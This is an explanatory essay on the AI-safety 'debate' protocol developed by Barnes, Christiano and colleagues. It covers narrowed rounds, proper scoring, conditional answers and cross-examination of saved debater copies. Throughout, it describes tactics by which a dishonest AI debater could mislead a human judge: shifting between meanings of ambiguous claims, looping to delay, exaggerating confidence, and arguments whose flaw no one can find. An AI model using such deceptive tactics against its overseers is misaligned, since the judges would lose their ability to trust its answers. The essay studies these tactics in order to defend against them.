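These limits keep the reading short even when the argument is large. Each round's two arguments and two sets of objections total at most 1,000 characters, so five rounds contain at most about 850 words. If every argument contains four claims, five rounds can lead to any of 4⁵ = 1,024 claims at the bottom of the argument tree, but the debaters write out only the claims along the path they take.

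The team had not decided who should choose among the challenged objections in step 4. In the meantime, they let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately hard test. An honest debater who wins under this rule can defend whichever disputed point the opponent chooses, so a fairer rule should only help. A loss is harder to interpret, because it might reveal a weakness in the format or only mean that the dishonest debater kept the debate away from the flaw in their argument.

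### Eight primes or nine?

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rules with a small version of the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper. The question is how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

To defend nine, the dishonest debater has to count an extra prime somewhere. They claim that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. The count for the upper half is correct, but the lower half contains only 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the honest debater objects that there are four primes up to 10. If the dishonest debater conceded this, their two counts would add up to eight. They therefore have to challenge the objection, which becomes the topic of the next round.

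In that round, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10. They can argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is correct, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime, but the second depends on what "between" means. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but then the debater has counted 5 twice and the total of five does not follow. If the range starts after 5, the only prime in it is 7, so the second count is wrong.

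Before writing any objections, the honest debater uses cross-examination to make the dishonest one say which meaning they intend. The dishonest debater answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The two ranges now fit together, but the count of two is wrong, so the honest debater objects to that count. If the dishonest debater had chosen the other meaning, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts do not support the total.

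The last round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. The honest debater shows the judge the definition that the opponent gave. Nobody has an objection left to challenge, so the judge decides. The judge can test 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and see that only 7 is prime. The honest debater therefore wins the round and the whole debate about the primes up to 20.

The judge has not tested any number above 10, although half of the eight primes are in that range. The judge accepts the count of four for the upper half because both debaters accept it.

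### Why the judge assumes that one debater is honest

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater would always tell the truth and never try to mislead. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because an honest debater would have disputed a false one. A debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they have lied or misled. Barnes and colleagues thought that detecting a lie could be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

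The same assumption explains why a debate may not convince a reader who doesn't know the rules. Barnes told Filan (2021) that a transcript supports an answer only if the reader assumes that every unchallenged answer was correct. A reader who doubts the count for the upper half learns nothing about the total from seeing that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10.

The assumption that one debater is honest was true in the human experiments, because the researchers gave one person the honest role. When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides may be lying. The team argued that this possibility does not change which strategy is best, as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

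Suppose an honest debater wins 60% of debates against any dishonest opponent, and two honest debaters win 50% each. When two liars debate, at least one wins no more than half the time, and that debater could win 60% by becoming honest. The other would then win only 40%, and could raise this to 50% by becoming honest too. Once both are honest, neither gains by lying. This is true however badly the judge decides debates between two liars.

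The argument is sound, but its condition must hold for every dishonest strategy, including those nobody has thought of. It also depends on how people judge. Barnes told Filan that researchers can prove things about the structure of the game, but that this leaves open whether a person who has what they need will make the right decision.

### Learning to be less dishonest

Even if honesty is the best strategy, a model may not find it. Training usually improves a model in small steps, each of which has to increase its reward. Barnes and colleagues worried that their judges might prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but not reliably prefer a little dishonesty to a lot. A model that makes ten false claims per debate would then gain nothing by cutting them to five, so training in small steps would not lead it to honesty.

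A commenter on the report by Barnes and colleagues was more optimistic. If many debates end when one debater catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, suppose in each round one debater has a 30% chance of telling a lie that the opponent can expose, and the other has a 10% chance. In rounds where exactly one of them tells such a lie, the more dishonest debater is the one lying 79% of the time. A model would therefore benefit from lying less even before it became fully honest.

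The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about minor points. A debater who is about to be caught will argue that the point is irrelevant. If judges accept this too easily, much of the reward for telling fewer lies disappears. If they never accept it, a debater with the wrong answer can win because the opponent made a small mistake about something else. The calculation also assumes that the opponent can recognise the lies, which a model may not be able to do at the start of training.

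### What a concession means

The team also did not know what a judge should infer from a conceded objection. When a debate ended before the depth limit, judges had to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that nobody had an obvious, convincing objection to the remaining claims.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that these instructions were wrong. The right inference from a concession depends on why debaters concede, but debaters decide whether to concede partly based on what they expect the judge to infer.

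They gave the example of a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, who benefits from raising any objection with a better chance than that, even one that is probably mistaken. Suppose the objection has a 15% chance of succeeding in a further round. The honest debater then has an 85% chance of winning if they challenge it. If they would have an 88% chance after conceding it, they should concede. The judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although a debate about it would have shown the opposite 85% of the time.

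This is awkward for the honest debater, who is supposed to make only claims they believe. When they concede an objection, it becomes part of their argument, so here they have an incentive to adopt a statement they think is false. They can refuse, but in the example they lose three percentage points by doing so.

### When true claims have a false implication

In their 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano described several more problems and a rule to address each. By August 2020 the rules had grown enough that Barnes called them "somewhat complicated" in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She told Filan that the team thought changes to the mechanism had fixed the failure to focus on the right point. But the two reports do not compare win rates with and without any particular rule, so the case for each rule rests mainly on the reasoning behind it.

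Focusing each round on a single claim created a problem. A dishonest debater can mislead by combining true claims, as in the earlier argument that the ice a bubble lifts above the surface must raise the water level when it melts. An honest debater who must choose one of these claims for the next round ends up disputing something true.

The 2019 rules already let debaters object to the structure of an argument. The later rules made this a standard part of every round by adding the question "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The team called a debate about this question a meta-debate. The honest debater could choose this question as the next topic and argue that the opponent's claims, though true, did not support the opponent's answer.

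In the ice-cube example, the new round would be about whether the ice above the surface is enough to determine the water level. The honest debater could point out that the submerged part of the cube takes up 90 ml but melts into only about 64 ml of water. The opponent's argument left out that figure, which can now become the disputed claim. If the opponent denies it, another round can narrow the debate to the calculation.

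The meta-debate is therefore most useful when the honest debater can turn a misleading implication into a specific missing fact. Otherwise the judge still has to weigh the whole argument, which the rounds were supposed to avoid. Barnes also suggested to Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim used a dubious persuasive strategy. This would extend the idea from an argument's logic to its rhetoric.

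### Which answer is better?

The original format required a verdict on a claim, but some claims are hard to call true or false. Barnes and Christiano used the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is not true, but calling it false may suggest that he has hair, and debating the word "false" would waste time.

The researchers solved this by having the debaters answer questions. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, "there is no King of France" is a better answer than "yes". The judge can see this without deciding in what way "the King of France is bald" is false.

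Approximate answers cause the same difficulty in physics. A solid 90 g ice cube floats with about 8 ml of ice above the surface, or more exactly 8.1 ml. The claim "8 ml of the ice is above the surface" is therefore false if the judge reads it strictly. But if the other debater says 20 ml, the judge should have no trouble choosing between the two answers.

Under the revised rules, each debater supports their main answer with several smaller questions and answers. The opponent can propose a different answer to any of these questions. In the prime example, the dishonest debater would ask how many primes there are up to 10 and answer five, and the honest debater would answer four. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees a main question with two competing answers, and the smaller questions and answers that support them. The judge picks the better main answer from this fairly small amount of text.

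The change also makes purely destructive criticism less useful, because a debater who rejects an answer has to defend another one. This partly addresses Hubinger's worry that attacking might be easier than defending. But the alternative doesn't have to be precise. A debater can still answer "it depends", and the judge must decide whether that is more helpful than a definite answer that may be wrong.

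The two answers do not have to be opposites. In the comments on the report by Barnes and colleagues, someone passed on a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, that the same procedure could compare any two propositions. The reply was that the format already allowed arbitrary questions and answers.

### Paying to choose the next topic

Someone still has to decide which disagreement the debaters pursue. Always letting the dishonest debater decide had been a temporary test. In one alternative, each debater would propose a topic and one of the two would be chosen at random, which would regularly give the honest debater a chance to move the debate towards the flaw.

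The dishonest debater could exploit this too, by asking the same question every time they got to choose. Barnes and Christiano called this looping, and noted that such a debate could go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand. A depth limit would end the debate, but the judge might then have to guess. Barnes and colleagues had already listed delay and confusion as ways a dishonest debater might force a draw.

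The solution was to charge a few points for choosing the next topic. After every round, each debater says if they would pay this price. If only one would, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both would, a random draw decides between them. If neither would, the debate ends.

The scoring favours honesty. Suppose a debater loses 2 points for each choice and gains 100 for exposing a clear error in the opponent's argument. An honest debater who knows of an error they can reach with five choices loses 10 points and gains 100, finishing 90 points ahead. The exact numbers don't matter much, as long as the reward exceeds the points lost in reaching the error.

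The dishonest debater can also use 10 points on five choices to examine the honest debater's argument. But if that argument contains no error, they can't win those points back. Each time they return to an old question, they lose another 2 points and get no closer to an error. They can still delay the debate while their points last, but they end up behind in a debate that would otherwise be a draw.

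A higher penalty per choice would discourage delay more strongly, but debaters would also lose more points when exposing deep errors. At 2 points per choice, the penalty would cancel an honest debater's gain from exposing an error fifty choices down. Fifty choices are still enough to find one faulty step among more than 10¹⁵ if each choice halves the part of the argument that remains.

Requiring debaters to give up points to continue also makes the end of a debate easier to interpret. If neither debater will give up 2 points, neither expects to gain more than that by continuing. This is probably better evidence than a concession, which a debater may make for tactical reasons. But it only shows what the debaters expect, and both may have missed a real error.

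The honest debater also has to know where the error is. A debater who guesses which half contains the error, five times in a row, has only a 1 in 32 chance of reaching it, and so would give up 10 points for an expected reward of about 3. A debater who can only guess does better to keep the 10 points, even though the opponent's answer is wrong.

### Scoring uncertain answers

Honest debaters are often uncertain, since they may lack evidence about the world or may not have worked out all the consequences of what they know. The rules therefore have to let them state probabilities. But simply awarding the win to the better answer would then encourage overconfidence, as Barnes and Christiano showed with an example.

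Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and the dishonest debater's answer then looks slightly better because it is closer to 100%. If training rewards only the number of wins, the model will learn to exaggerate.

The team's solution was a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the highest expected score when they state the probabilities they really believe. They chose a rule based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Informally, the score measures how much the evidence favours one debater over the other. The team also trained debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

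The simplest version is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what actually happened. If the true probability is p and a debater states q, their expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. Any other answer lowers the expected score. The 98% example gives these scores:

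| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |

The dishonest debater usually comes out ahead, but only by about 0.02. When the claim is false, they lose by more than 5, because the honest debater gave that outcome 200 times as much probability. The honest debater's average lead is

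0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298 ≈ 0.086 nats.

This score is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Over 100 such claims, the honest debater would expect to do slightly worse on 98 and still finish 8.6 nats ahead. Counting wins, as the team's original 90% target did, would therefore be misleading for questions like this one.

In a real debate, there may be no independent record of whether the claim was true, so the score may have to depend on the judge's own estimate. With the figures above, the honest answer gets the better expected score as long as the judge thinks the claim is less than about 99.6% likely to be true. A slightly overconfident judge would reward the exaggeration, so the scoring rule gives debaters the right incentive only if the judge can tell a very likely claim from a nearly certain one.

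### When one answer depends on another

Scoring each probability separately also causes a problem when the claims are related. Barnes and Christiano considered a dishonest debater who argues that if claims A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is confident in their answer for other reasons, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which one is false.

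If the honest debater considers claims A and B equally suspect, they will give each a 50% chance of being true. Someone who treats the claims as independent would multiply these figures and conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. The honest debater believes this chance is zero, but cannot express that by giving a separate probability for each claim.

The revised rules therefore make answers conditional. When one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the asker's answers to the earlier questions were correct. The honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has a 0% chance if A is true, which multiply to a zero chance that both are true.

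The difference grows with the length of the argument. Suppose the dishonest debater makes ten claims, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but considers each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives the whole argument a 35% chance of being sound, although the honest debater knows it is unsound.

With conditional answers, the honest debater still gives the first claim a 90% chance. If it is true, the false claim must be one of the other nine, so the second claim gets 8/9. The third gets 7/8, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth. If the first nine are all true, the tenth must be false, so it gets zero. The product is

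9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0,

which is the chance the honest debater actually gives to the argument as a whole.

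## How did ambiguous wording defeat the rules, and what did cross-examination change?

Rules that narrow a debate to one claim only work if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout. Debaters could seldom describe a physical concept precisely in 250 characters, especially to a judge unfamiliar with it, so many claims had more than one reasonable reading. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could exploit this by seeing which part of their argument their opponent attacked, then saying they had meant whatever suited them best.

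An argument of this kind leads to a false conclusion, Y, as follows:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y is true.

X can be read in two ways. X₁ is true but does not imply Y, and X₂ implies Y but is false. The argument fails under either reading, but the dishonest debater can still defend each step separately, using X₁ if the opponent challenges step 1 (that X is true) and X₂ if the opponent challenges step 2 (that X implies Y).

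This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In a narrowed debate, however, the bold claim can be the safer one, because if the opponent has challenged only step 2, nobody in that round is asking whether X₂ is true.

The judge can't simply rule against whoever makes an ambiguous claim, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will inevitably be ambiguous too.

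### The iceberg's displacement

In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that the melting ice would make the bath overflow. Their reason was that the iceberg sinks further once the air has escaped, which increases its displacement.

The 90 g ice cube with a 20 ml bubble below the waterline shows what is wrong with this. If the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the cube sinks until the ice alone displaces 90 ml:

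| Volume below the surface | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ice | 70 ml | 90 ml |
| Air | 20 ml | 0 ml |
| Total | 90 ml | 90 ml |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases from 70 ml to 90 ml, but the bath doesn't overflow because 20 ml of water has flowed into the hollow. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make a full bath overflow, but its displacement stays at 90 ml.

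The dishonest debater could claim to be talking about the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase, and about the whole iceberg when the honest debater disputed the overflow.

In a free-form debate, both uses of the phrase would at least appear in the same discussion, but under the later rules the debate follows only one branch of the argument. If the next round is about whether the displacement increases, nobody discusses the overflow, and the ice-only reading looks reasonable. Barnes told Filan that a judge who sees the phrase in one context can easily miss the conflict with its use in another. Taking a small claim out of a long argument also removes the surrounding text that might have shown what it meant.

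An honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge by saying that the opponent first used the claim to show that the total displacement increases, but is now defending only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues suggested a version of this reply that is 222 characters long, which leaves almost no room for anything else. They thought it might sometimes work, but it did not seem to work reliably. Displacement is also a fairly simple concept, and they expected the problem to be much worse with less familiar ones.

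The honest debater could instead ask what the opponent means before choosing which step to challenge. If X has only two readings, one question is enough. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" has more than two:

- "The iceberg" may or may not include the air.
- "Displacement" may mean the volume of ice below the surface, or the volume of water that the ice's weight displaces. In the example, these are 70 ml and 90 ml.
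- "Weight" may mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after allowing for the buoyancy of the surrounding air.
- The displaced fluid may be water, air or both.

Each of these choices could make a statement about displacement true or false. Settling them all would use up the judge's time, and the dishonest debater could exploit any choice left open.

### How cross-examination works

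The team's solution was to let debaters question a copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. Under the rules of late 2019, it works like this:

1. Whenever a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer to a question, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later, the opponent chooses one of these statements and writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
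3. The copy saved when the debater wrote the statement answers in at most 200 characters. It knows what had happened up to then, but not which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.
4. The opponent can ask the question several times, for example ten, each time getting a fresh answer.
5. The opponent can quote one of these questions and answers to the judge in place of an argument. The transcript shows who gave the answer.

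The judge reads only the parts of the cross-examination that a debater quotes, so most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time. In the prime-number example, the honest debater could use this questioning to settle what "between 5 and 10" meant before raising an objection.

In effect, a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. A dishonest debater who has just written "the iceberg's displacement increases" doesn't yet know whether the opponent will attack the increase or the overflow. The saved copy lacks that information too, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

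If the copy chooses between two meanings at random, with equal odds, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512, so the honest debater can almost always quote two that contradict each other. If the copy nearly always gives the same meaning, the honest debater can treat that meaning as a commitment and challenge whichever step is false under it.

The dishonest debater can use these rules too. If an honest debater misunderstands a question 5% of the time, then over ten attempts the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Letting debaters choose among several answers therefore helps the honest debater only if honest debaters are very consistent.

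### Three possible replies about the iceberg

Barnes and colleagues worked through how the iceberg debate would go. The honest debater would ask the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

If the copy usually says "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases, but attacks the argument that this causes the overflow, which needs the *total* displacement to increase. The opponent can no longer say that the phrase included the air, because the honest debater can quote the copy's answer.

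If the copy usually says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more water. The air escapes instead of sinking lower with the ice, so the total is unchanged.

The copy may also refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If the copy still refuses, the honest debater can quote the refusal to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

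This last case is the least certain, because the judge has to decide whether the complaint was reasonable. But if a dishonest debater's copy refuses to say whether a claim is true, the debater can't easily rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues expected that a debater would eventually have to commit to something specific to make an argument.

The team reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that she was most pleased with the cross-examination rule, and she listed ambiguity among the problems she thought the team had fixed.

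Cross-examination can clarify what a debater meant, but not what the original question meant, since neither debater wrote it. One reader of the first report gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which may have no correct answer because "alive" is too vague. In the physics experiments, the question-definer dealt with unclear wording. For questions in general, it was still unclear whether the meaning should include things the asker did not know at the time, according to a reply to another reader.

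### Where the idea came from

Barnes had first looked for a way to make debaters commit to all their claims in advance. They would list every claim they might use, and could then make a move only by referring to a claim on the list.

She gave up on this because a debater can't predict everything an opponent might ask. Even in the format with five rounds and four claims per argument, a debater would have to write down 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 claims, and an opponent could still look for questions the list did not cover.

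Barnes told Filan that she discussed the difficulty with Christiano, and she thought he mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. Barnes said the idea was "mostly not me", and the team also credited a conversation with Voss in its first report.

Cross-examination has much the same effect as the abandoned list. A debater has to be ready to answer questions about any part of the argument, but writes down only the answers the opponent asks for. Debaters can also use cross-examination to find out early which claims they agree on, or to make an opponent take a position.

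A reader of Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 report suggested a format closer to the original plan, in which each debater would write a detailed argument in advance and the opponent could quote from it to expose a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The reply in the report's comments was that this would work and was close to how people might run debates in practice. But it only works for arguments short enough to write out in full. In complexity theory, it limits debate to MA, the class of problems for which a judge can check a written proof in polynomial time with the help of random choices. The team had hoped to use debate for arguments far too long to write down.

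### A computation too large to describe

Ambiguity also limits debate in theory. Suppose a computer program runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the dishonest debater makes a false claim about the computer's final state (the full contents of its memory). The debaters can keep halving the disputed part, as in the prime-counting game, with the dishonest debater giving the state at each midpoint. If n = 40, the program runs for about 10¹² steps, and forty halvings leave a single step for the judge to check.

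This works if the debater can write down each state in full. But a program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps can use up to 2⁴⁰ bits of memory, or about 137 gigabytes, and the judge reads only a few hundred words. The dishonest debater therefore has to describe the midpoint loosely, and the description will fit many possible states.

At first, the honest debater can deal with this. In the example Barnes and colleagues used, only one midpoint follows from the known starting state, and only one leads to the false final state. These two midpoints must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for the value of a bit where they differ and learns which half to challenge.

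After another round or two, the debate is about a stretch of the computation whose start, midpoint and end are all described loosely. A huge number of midpoints may be consistent with some reading of the start, and a huge number with some reading of the end, even though none is consistent with both. The honest debater can't practically ask enough questions to find out which half is wrong. Whichever half they choose, the opponent can pick a reading that makes it correct.

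Cross-examination avoids this because the honest debater can ask the copy saved at the start of the debate for any one bit of memory at any one step. In the example, there are 2⁴⁰ bits and about 2⁴⁰ steps, so identifying one bit at one step takes only 80 bits of text, or ten ordinary characters. The copy can therefore commit to a set of values too large for anyone to write down.

If the copy gives the same value more than half the time for every bit at every step, the honest debater can proceed as if the opponent had published all these values. The honest debater repeatedly chooses the half of the remaining steps that contains an error, until the dispute is about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

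The dishonest debater can now either repeat the values that the copy would give, which lets the judge see that the step is wrong, or change at least one bit to make the step look right. If they change a bit, the honest debater asks the copy for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts the new value.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In complexity theory, cross-examination expands the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

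Without cross-examination, a debate whose transcript the judge can read in polynomial time can only solve problems in PSPACE. A computer can find the best moves by trying each possible continuation in turn. It can erase each continuation before trying the next, so it needs only enough memory to hold one transcript.

That method fails once debaters can question saved copies. A copy doesn't know which continuation it is in, so it must use the same plan for answering in all of them. A computer searching for the best play can therefore no longer consider the continuations one at a time.

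The debater and the saved copies are like a team whose members can't share what they know. Demaine and Heroor (2014) describe team games in which players have incomplete information in their MIT lecture notes, *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*. These games are in NEXPTIME (also called NEXP) if the number of moves has a fixed limit. OpenAI's team gave its own proof in a separate document on team games. One reader found it hard to follow and asked the team to state the theorem in standard terms.

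The proof depends on strong assumptions about the debaters. The honest debater must know what the saved copy will answer, or at least how often it will give each answer. Barnes and colleagues justified this by assuming that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows.

A reader objected that identical copies can still know different things. If two copies race to solve different puzzles, each will think about its own puzzle, even if both can see everything, and in a debate each might likewise concentrate on its own argument. The reply was that one model could play both debaters and share its internal computations between them. This would make it more plausible that both debaters know the same things, but developers would have to build the debaters this way, because merely copying a model would not be enough.

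The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, as the 2018 result did. Barnes told Filan that this was "a totally unreasonable assumption" for real models. Cross-examination makes the opponent commit to an argument, but the honest debater must still find the flaw in it.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger compared several training proposals by the hardest problems they could handle. He put debate with cross-examination in NEXP, above ordinary debate in PSPACE. He assumed that the human could do any polynomial-time computation, that the models could be arbitrarily powerful, and that training had made them optimal. Such results mean that the model's answer is correct under these assumptions, but the human may still be unable to verify it.

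A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that nobody can build the optimal players these proofs describe, because no machine can be built to solve problems outside P. The proofs would then have little bearing on the models developers train. Another commenter replied that complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, not whether a person can solve a particular case. People can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is technically easy. The second commenter thought results about optimal play were still useful, as they are for other learning algorithms.

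If the best strategy under a set of rules is dishonest, better training will make the problem worse, so it is useful to know that cross-examination removes one such strategy. But a model with limited computing power may still fail to learn the honest strategy or be unable to carry it out.

### From saved copies to written transcripts

Cross-examination is easy to carry out with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define it as questioning independent copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. They point out that developers can do this with a single model by removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input before asking the question.

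*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later used the term somewhat differently, for a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one wrong step. The judge reads the location of the alleged error and checks only that step. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 for the location, and three for the step's claimed result and its two inputs.

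This version needs no saved copy, because the written record already stops a debater from changing the values later. It saves the judge time, but the debater still has to write everything out. The 2026 paper still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

### What to do with human debaters

OpenAI's team could not save a copy of a person, so it proposed two substitute rules intended to give human debaters the same incentives.

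The simpler option was to replay part of the debate. If a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, both return to the round where the statement appeared. The debater confirms what they meant, and the opponent can then respond differently. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater who expected "only the ice" but heard "ice and air" could go back and challenge the other step.

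If a debate ends without anyone going back, both debaters must have been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which is equivalent to having committed to those answers at the start. The December 2020 version therefore encouraged debaters to discuss in advance, as much as possible, how they would answer questions.

This method depends on good faith. A debater who expects to lose could keep giving surprising answers so that the debate never ends. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that a debate could in principle take exponentially long. They thought it was acceptable to ask people to cooperate, because saved copies would enforce the same commitments on models. But because these debates relied on the liar not to abuse the rule, they could not test how a determined liar would behave under cross-examination.

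The other substitute used teams of two. Suppose Alice and Amy are on one team and Bob and Ben on the other. Amy and Ben leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean. Both of them can read the notes, but the judge can't.

In round 5, Alice asks Bob what he meant by something he wrote in round 2. She suspects his answer depends on what has happened since round 2, so she challenges it. Ben then reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. Amy reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben. If she is right, Alice and Amy win.

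If Bob has been changing his meaning to suit the current round, his answer should differ from Ben's in a predictable way, and Amy should usually be able to tell them apart. If Bob has written clear notes and kept to them, the two answers should match. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they published it, and they expected it to need some changes.

### Problems with the team version

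Readers of the first report soon found problems. Amy has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if she learns nothing from the answers. A dishonest team with only a 10% chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a challenge, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

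A challenge also informs the challenger's partner, who gets to read the whole debate. Alice might therefore challenge just to let Amy know what has happened, so that they could coordinate later. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team could not.

One reader suggested letting Alice ask a yes-or-no question, with her team winning if Bob and Ben gave different answers. This removes Amy's guess, but Alice could ask about something so obscure that even honest partners would disagree. Bob and Ben could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Another reader suggested reversing the question at random for one of them, so that if Bob's honest answer was "yes", Ben's would be "no". But that would only work if the partners couldn't tell which version they had received.

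Yes-or-no questions can also miss some kinds of cheating. Suppose Bob is meant to be thinking of a secret word, but changes it whenever Alice gets close. Ben can name the word from Bob's notes only if Bob chose one in advance, but if Ben just has to say whether there is a word, Bob can tell him in the notes to say yes. Free-text answers avoid this, but someone then has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. "Dog" and "canine" may be equivalent in one debate but not in another.

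In the version that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the teammate joins the debate, reads only up to the original statement, and answers the cross-examination questions. Debaters have a reason to write clear notes because their teammates will rely on them. This version removes the 50% chance of winning by a blind guess, but two honest people may still give different answers when the notes don't cover a question.

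### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues had another concern that also applies to models. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies give consistent answers, because the opponent then can't quote a contradiction. It also benefits if the opponent can't predict those answers, because the opponent then doesn't know which step to challenge. These two aims conflict when the opponent is another copy of the same model.

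The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors with two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, and a team loses if its two members make different moves. Teammates cannot coordinate without the other team finding out.

If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If teammates choose at random to be unpredictable, they will make the same move only a third of the time. Whatever one team does, the other can find a response that beats it. The game therefore has no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies where neither team could do better by changing only its own.

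Barnes and colleagues thought that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium either, and that models trained on it might behave strangely or never settle on a strategy. An honest debater who can defend a correct answer doesn't need to be unpredictable, so this problem should mainly affect dishonest play. But a model may play dishonestly for much of its training, and the NEXP theorem does not show whether it would ever learn to stop.

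## How can a dishonest debater use an argument whose flaw no one can find?

A person can understand an argument and still be unable to find its flaw. In 2019, Barnes could not find the flaw in an argument she had made herself.

She was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. A sound case for unequal distances would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. The argument she made for the dishonest side, which Barnes and colleagues describe in their report, involved neither:

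1. By Bernoulli's principle, which applies when no energy is lost, a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster at the same height.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Water from the higher-pressure pipe therefore squirts further.

As the honest debater, Barnes was "pretty sure" that this was wrong, but she could not point to the flaw.

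A similar puzzle from the University of Illinois physics course suggests where the flaw may have been. A bucket of water has a hole near the bottom and a pipe that starts near the top and bends down to the height of the hole. Water leaves both at the same speed. At a given height, the sum of the pressure and the energy of motion is constant, so water under higher pressure moves more slowly. When the water reaches the open air, its pressure drops to that of the atmosphere and the difference turns into speed, so both jets end up equally fast. If Barnes's pipes worked this way, step 3 was wrong because it ignored the speed the water already had. It sounds right because it is true of water that starts from rest.

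The honest debater could still have made the perpetual-motion argument to the judge, which was simpler and perhaps more compelling. But Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments about unfamiliar physics. The rules were meant to reduce the dispute to one small claim.

### When an argument is too long for both debaters

The Bernoulli argument has only a few steps, and a better physicist might have found the flaw quickly. Barnes and colleagues were more worried about arguments too long for either debater to work through, such as a huge computation. Under the 2019 rules, the judge assumed an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

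Suppose the question is whether any string of 40 zeros and ones meets a certain condition. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string exists, but doesn't know which one it is. The dishonest debater claims that no string starting with 0 meets the condition, and that no string starting with 1 does either. If exactly one string meets it, one of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half by the next digit, and the honest debater guesses again. After 40 guesses, the honest debater has about a one in a trillion chance of having reached the right string.

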